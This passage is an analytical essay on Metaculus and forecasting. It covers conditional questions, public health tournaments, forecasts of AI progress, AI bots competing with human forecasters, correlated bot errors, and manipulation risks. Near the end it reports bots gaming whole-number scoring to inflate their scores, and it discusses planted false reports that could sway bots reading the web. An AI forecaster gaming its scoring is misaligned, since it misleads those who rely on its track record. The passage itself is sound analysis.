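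A more practical option is to ask about decisions that are close to being made. Just before a vote on the subsidy, everyone can see whether the economy is good, so people learn little about it from the result and most of the distortion disappears. Chevalier suggests questions of this kind, such as what Britain's GDP would be in 2030 if it voted to leave the EU in 2016. But these forecasts arrive when the options are already fixed and there is little time to improve them. Outsiders can also learn something from a late decision. If a board keeps an unpopular chief executive, they may reasonably guess that it has seen good figures they haven't.

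Chevalier also proposes asking forecasters directly how much a policy would change an outcome. Metaculus could combine their answers, giving more weight to people with good track records, but it could not score the answers against what happened. Dempsey's reason for trusting a forecast at all was that it could be checked in this way.

### The branch that nobody can score

Ordinary conditional forecasts have a milder form of the same weakness. Once a government has adopted a policy, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so the platform scores the forecast that assumed the policy and cancels the other. Suppose one forecaster gives an outcome a 57% chance with a subsidy and 28% without it, while another gives 57% and 50%. The gap is 29 points for the first and 7 for the second, but both receive identical scores if the government adopts the subsidy.

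Over many questions, a platform could check whether its forecasts of what would happen if a policy were adopted are calibrated for the policies that were adopted, and do the same for rejected policies. Good calibration in both cases would be evidence that both forecasts in a new pair deserve some trust. It would not show that the difference between them is the policy's effect, because calibrated forecasts can also reflect other differences between the circumstances in which policies are adopted and rejected.

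Forecasts about unlikely policies get even less scrutiny. In *Will a new federal "Cash for Clunkers" program be passed into law*, RyanBeck asked about a scheme to pay people for scrapping old cars, and 33 forecasters gave it a 6% chance of passing before 2027. The forecast on the linked conditional question was a ZEV share of 48% in 2030 if the program passed. By the crowd's estimate, there was a 94% chance that Metaculus would never score that forecast. Forecasters therefore have the least reason to be accurate about the bold policies that a reformer wants to know about.

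### From a forecast to a decision

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who began competing on Metaculus in March 2020, set out three requirements for a forecast to have an effect: the question must bear on an important decision, the forecast must be accurate and trustworthy enough to rely on, and an institution must be willing to use it. Lifland had seen organisations ask for forecasts and get little they could use, and so doubted that willingness was the main obstacle, at least among effective altruism charities and funders.

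Lifland blamed the difficulty of writing good questions and the incentives of the platforms. Leaderboards rewarded people for spending a little time on many questions, while an important one might need days of research. Lifland had spent months updating forecasts on every Metaculus question due within 18 months to climb the rankings. Competition also discouraged people from sharing what they knew, because when Lifland explained a forecast, the crowd moved towards it and Lifland's advantage shrank. Lifland suggested several solutions, including prizes for comments. The Climate Tipping Points Tournament offered 19 such prizes, yet the scrappage question still had no comments in November 2024, more than a year after the deadline.

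Metaculus reached a similar diagnosis under Turan. Chevalier lists three preconditions for forecasts to improve decisions: they must be trustworthy, people must be able to interpret them, and the questions must be relevant. To judge relevance, Chevalier asks whether a question is confounded and whether a definite answer would change anyone's mind. Chevalier is more cautious than Dempsey and admits that nobody knows the best way to meet these preconditions. The list omits Lifland's condition that an institution be willing to use the forecasts. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* cites research finding that policymakers often ignore predictions, which is a reason to include that condition.

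It is hard to ensure in advance that a forecast will be relevant to a decision, because the choices change. In Metaculus' *Will the US eliminate or delay the critical mineral and battery component*, forecasters gave an 18% chance that the United States would drop or delay the rules on where the parts of a subsidised electric car must come from. Congress then abolished the tax credits. Federal incentives for buyers ended in late September 2025, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). A forecast about whether the rules for a subsidy will be relaxed is little help to someone deciding whether to keep it.

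### Public health

The best-documented official uses of Metaculus come from public health. During the pandemic, Metaculus ran the Keep Virginia Safe tournament with the state's health department and the University of Virginia. According to christian, who posts company news on the Effective Altruism Forum, the department used the forecasts in its planning sessions and shared them with local health staff, state epidemiologists and the governor's office. Justin Crow, an official at the department, said the forecasts had left Virginia "better able to navigate the Delta and Omicron waves".

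This is good evidence that the forecasts reached decision-makers, but weaker evidence that they changed any decisions, since Crow was congratulating the winners and did not name a decision that would have gone differently without the forecasts. The partners later held a second tournament, with $20,000 in prizes, which suggests that the department found the first worth repeating. Lifland counted Virginia among a handful of possible successes, along with forecasts for the local government in El Paso, Texas, and others sent to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but was unsure how much the CDC forecasts had affected the agency's decisions.

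Metaculus later contributed to the CDC's influenza forecasts. Between October 2023 and March 2024, its forecasters made weekly predictions of when and how high flu hospitalisations would peak in ten US states. Thomas McAndrew's laboratory at Lehigh University used these predictions to train a model that covered all 50. His team found that giving more weight to forecasters with better records tended to improve accuracy, a clearer gain than Metaculus had found across its own questions. But the crowd's median forecast of the peak's height was too low at first, and even the weighted forecast of its timing was late, identifying the right week only after the peak had passed, which would have been too late for a hospital deciding when to add beds.

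In both cases forecasters predicted the course of an epidemic, and the announcements don't describe any comparison of policies. Such forecasts avoid most of the problems with conditional forecasts. A health department that expects a large wave in January can arrange staff and beds without knowing its cause, and it will soon find out whether the forecast was right.

Some of Metaculus's more recent projects are outside government. Its home page in early 2025 featured Threshold 2030, for which 30 economists and AI policy experts forecast the economic effects of AI. Schoenegger has studied whether forecasts help the people who receive them. In two studies with colleagues at the London School of Economics, decision-makers read a report of Metaculus forecasts and then made their own predictions on related questions. The team was still analysing the results when christian announced the work.

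## How AI could weaken or strengthen collective forecasting

In her known statements on AI, Dempsey treats it as something to forecast. In her September 2022 letter, published by Metaculus, she wrote that AI development promises "both enormous risks and opportunities for society". To help people through the period ahead, she announced an AI forecasting team led by Lawrence Phillips, who had been a machine learning engineer at the company. Metaculus advertised for staff who would combine crowd forecasts with quantitative models and share the results with AI researchers and decision-makers. Dempsey did not discuss how AI might affect forecasting itself or public reasoning, and no later statement of hers on either is known. Arguments about those effects come from Metaculus under Turan and from other forecasters and critics.

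### Forecasts of AI progress

Metaculus was forecasting AI long before the letter. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus's AI Progress Tournament, which offered prize money and had 111 questions about outcomes six months to more than six years away. Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023 in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Forecasters assigned probabilities across a range of possible values, and a score of zero was no better than spreading the probability evenly. The combined forecast scored 0.70 on average, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site.

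Overall, the forecasts did not lean towards fast or slow progress. But forecasters underestimated how well AI systems would do on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubted that the overestimates meant much. One computing measure tracked supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of new papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines.

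Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress on benchmarks. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

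| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
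| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's. Todd attributes the errors partly to misreading how scores rise. If a score has just gone from 2% to 4%, an equal step on a logarithmic curve would take it from 10% to 20%, but it is easy to expect only 12%. In early 2025 it was also unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would last, and Todd often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends.

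Most of these misses come from the same mistake about the pace of progress, so they are less independent than they look in the table. Forecasters were also right about GDP and employment, which matter a great deal to governments. Most expected no large effects on either by now, and there have been none. But the bias on benchmarks has lasted. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in early summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. (These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize.) In September, as Todd notes, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

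This weakens the claim that forecasts help society prepare for AI, because people have too little time when AI advances sooner than forecast. Todd had expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. A ministry that planned around that date would have been more than three years late. The superforecasters had the best records in geopolitics, so their poor results also cast some doubt on Dempsey's view that analysts should earn trust through their records. These results fit her 2020 article, which gave extra weight to subject expertise, better than they fit the FAS interview.

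Her argument about feedback also holds up better. Because Todd had predicted specific numbers rather than just "rapid progress", the errors were plain by the end of 2025, and Todd's later forecasts were more accurate.

### AI systems as forecasters

Under Turan, Metaculus began to test whether AI could do the forecasting. Since the third quarter of 2024 it has run tournaments for bots, which are language models connected to software that searches for news, prompts the model several times and combines its answers. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* compare these bots with people. In early 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, and ten Pro Forecasters answered 99 of them. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had 90 minutes and could not see the Pros' answers. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions,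 so that luck on the shared ones could not affect which bots were chosen, and compared the team's combined forecasts with those of the Pros.

If the event happens, the bot team scores 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability). A score of −20 means that where the Pros gave the actual outcome 70%, the bots typically gave it about 57%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores to date:

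| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant lead for Pros? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In summer 2026 the difference was tiny. If the Pros gave 70%, the bots would typically have given 69.8%. But with about 100 shared questions a season, the test can miss a real gap. The spring result was compatible with anything from a Pro lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4. Pros also took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually for the summer.

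Results in open contests are similar. A system built by the company Mantic placed eighth of more than 500 entrants in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest for people and bots. That rank slightly overstates its performance, because many entrants answer only a few questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's own analyses, only 51 people forecast on more than three-quarters of that season's questions. In spring 2026, a bot from another company, Preseen, finished third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that by 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, but the leaderboard is public. A Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck affects the rankings.

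The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. Good Judgment objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, while AI systems now answer different questions, with scores statistically adjusted for difficulty. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The Metaculus tournaments are a more direct comparison that avoids this problem, and they also point to near-parity.

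A worse flaw in earlier claims of parity was that researchers often tested models on questions that had already resolved, so the answer could leak in through a search result or the model's training data. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which researchers told models to ignore information they had about an outcome, yet these models still did far better than models without that information. Live tournaments rule out such leaks because nobody knows the answers yet.

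People disagree about how much further AI forecasting can improve. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of what decides an election is chance and good forecasters are already close to the limit of what can be predicted. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, there is no decisive answer yet, but results from the next year or two should settle the question. The results so far fit both views, since bots would have to match human forecasters before they could clearly beat them.

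### What cheap forecasts make possible

AI could remove one practical limit on Dempsey's programme, the supply of forecasters, even without getting more accurate. Only ten people answered the tournament question about state mandates for electric cars. Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, for the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast was 7%, took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is encouraging but proves little about accuracy, as all three could be wrong in the same way and nobody will know before 2040. The low price is more important, since a team of human superforecasters might charge tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks.

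At FutureSearch's price of $8 per forecast, it becomes feasible to ask about a policy under many different circumstances, which is one remedy for confounding in conditional forecasts. Alexander imagines combining ten yes-or-no factors, which would take 1,024 forecasts. That would cost about $8,000, and no crowd of volunteers would make that many forecasts. However, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it in about late 2025. The institute is now using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study the problem. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see both outcomes, so they can score forecasts that could never be checked in real life.

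AI could also check forecasts against each other. Suppose a site forecasts a 20% chance that a law will pass, and a 60% chance that a sales target will be met if it passes and 30% if it doesn't. The overall chance of meeting the target must then be 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%. If the site's separate forecast for the target is 50%, at least one of the four numbers is wrong. Software can run such checks across thousands of questions, which people rarely do. In The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, suggests that linked forecasts could grow into a consistent model of the world. This is still conjecture, and making forecasts consistent can spread a mistake if the site adjusts the others to fit a number that is wrong.

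Some AI forecasts already come with published reasoning. FutureSearch's answer on respiratory infections included 212 sources and an argument that readers could dispute, including the point that the country doesn't measure colds well enough to verify a halving. Chevalier wanted forecasts to show their assumptions in this way, and most human forecasters don't write that much for a single question. Some evidence suggests that AI help also improves people's own judgement. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study of 991 people in which access to an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, made forecasts 24–28% more accurate. But participants conversed with the assistant, so the study doesn't show that reading a finished AI report would help as much.

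### Shared errors

Dempsey told FAS that Metaculus was "sort of like a hive mind", in which independent forecasts let errors cancel out. Forecasts from a crowd of AI systems may be much less independent. If the correlation between forecasters' errors were 0.6, to take an illustrative figure, averaging 100 forecasts would reduce error only as much as averaging about 1.7 independent ones, by the formula for the error of an average (100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.6)). The true correlation for AI forecasters could be higher or lower.

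There is reason to expect bots' errors to overlap heavily, because many bot makers use the same model. Seven of the ten best bots in spring 2026 came from hobbyists, which looks like the network of "citizen scientists" that Dempsey had in mind. Yet when Metaculus surveyed independent bot makers, the ten highest-placed who replied were all using a recent version of OpenAI's GPT-5, and nine of them were using GPT-5.4. Bot makers know about the problem, and the best open-source entry included xAI's Grok because its errors overlapped less with those of the other models.

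Larger teams of bots have not done better. In spring, accuracy levelled off with teams of up to ten bots and declined with larger ones. In summer, Wilson found that all 274 bots together scored −12.08 against the Pros, while the ten best scored −0.26. Shared errors can't explain the whole decline, because they would only stop extra bots from helping. The weaker bots must have made the combined forecast less accurate. A platform therefore can't assume that adding bots will improve its forecasts.

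AI forecasters can also make the same errors as people. The best human and AI forecasters both gave a 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem, so comparing the two groups would not have revealed the error.

### Manipulation

The way these systems work suggests that planted evidence and fake participants could be threats, but both remain conjecture. A bot that reads hundreds of web pages in five minutes can do little to check who wrote them. Someone who published a set of false reports could shift many forecasts at once, especially if the bots used the same news service. People who bet on the outcome have a financial motive to do this. Astral Codex Ten mentions gamblers who threatened journalists into suppressing information that would have lost them a bet, and publishing a false article would be easier than making such threats.

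Fake participants would matter most on questions that few people answer. If eleven fake accounts had entered the same figure on the electric-car question, which had ten forecasters, that figure would have become the median. Metaculus's old weighted forecast would have given new accounts little influence, since they had no record of accuracy. The simpler Community Prediction lacks that protection, and it gives extra weight to recent forecasts, which would help a late attack. Many questions have far more forecasters, so the same attack would need more accounts and be easier to notice.

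Bot makers have gamed the scores on some numeric questions where only whole numbers were possible, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. Their bots put all their probability on whole numbers and none on the decimals in between, which people entering forecasts by hand could not easily do. According to Metaculus, this inflated scores without showing any skill, and the company changed the format of the questions where it found the trick. The bot makers were not trying to mislead the public, but bots that exploit weaknesses in the scoring can still make a track record less reliable.

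### Copying the machine

People who can get a good forecast for $8 may stop making their own. Each copied forecast enlarges the crowd without adding information and makes errors more correlated. Metaculus already hides its aggregate for a time after a question opens, but it can't hide an AI forecast that anyone can buy elsewhere. Copying would also reduce disagreement, which is a useful warning sign. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that Philip Tetlock became interested in expert judgement in the 1980s because respected analysts disagreed so deeply about the Cold War. If those analysts had all consulted the same model, they might have agreed without knowing any more than before.

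There is little evidence that people will copy AI forecasts too much. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* gives equal weight to the risks of trusting AI too much and too little. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten provides a possible example of too little trust. He asked two AI systems how likely a US–China treaty to slow down AI was, if verified by monitoring data centres, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose political allies were putting their money and energy into such a treaty, decided that this was probably not a question AI could forecast reliably. He may be right, because nobody has scored AI on many events of this kind, but someone who simply disliked the answer would say the same thing.

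### Whether forecasts make AI look inevitable

Saffron Huang, a researcher on Anthropic's societal impacts team, has a more basic objection to forecasting AI. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she responds to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress by a group that included experienced forecasters. Huang argues that the forecasters made one future seem almost inevitable by stressing their credentials and accuracy, even though they said they hoped it would not happen. In her view, readers learned what to expect but very little about what they could do. A friend of hers who works on AI safety found the scenario discouraging.

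Unlike an astronomer's forecast of an eclipse, a prominent AI forecast can affect what it predicts by influencing investors, governments and the companies it describes. Huang compares this to venture capital, where excitement about a technology attracts the money that makes it succeed. Her interviewer adds that confident forecasts of a Hillary Clinton victory in 2016 may have kept some of Clinton's supporters at home, but admits that this is hard to prove.

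Huang would rather have a good explanation of what drives AI than an accurate date. She points to a Metaculus question on whether AI will reach "human-machine parity" by 2040, which is decided by whether AI can match three graduate students on exam questions in physics, mathematics and computer science. A yes would not show whether AI had become generally capable or was just well suited to exams. This is a fair criticism of Dempsey's analogy with science, in which a successful prediction is supposed to support an explanation.

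One of the scenario's co-authors replied to Huang that they did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy and doubted they had so much influence. They planned to publish policy recommendations later, which he said people would understand better after seeing where events were heading by default. Huang thought he underrated his influence and asked why they had not waited to publish both together.

A better reply is to write scenarios that mark the points where someone has a choice, and to have forecasters give probabilities for what follows from each option. Huang and her interviewer suggest something similar, a branching story in which readers can follow different decisions to different endings. *AI 2027* has one such fork, where an oversight committee votes on whether to slow down, but Huang found it bleak that everything depended on a couple of votes. More forks, including some where legislatures,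 companies or voters decide, would show more readers a choice they could take part in.

Conditional questions would do the same on a forecasting platform. Besides asking when AI will be able to run a cyberattack unaided, Metaculus could ask how likely a major attack is by 2030 if Congress requires outside testing of new models, and if it doesn't. That presents the future as something people can still influence. But the gap between the two answers would be confounded, as in the subsidy example, because Congress is more likely to pass such a law after a serious incident.
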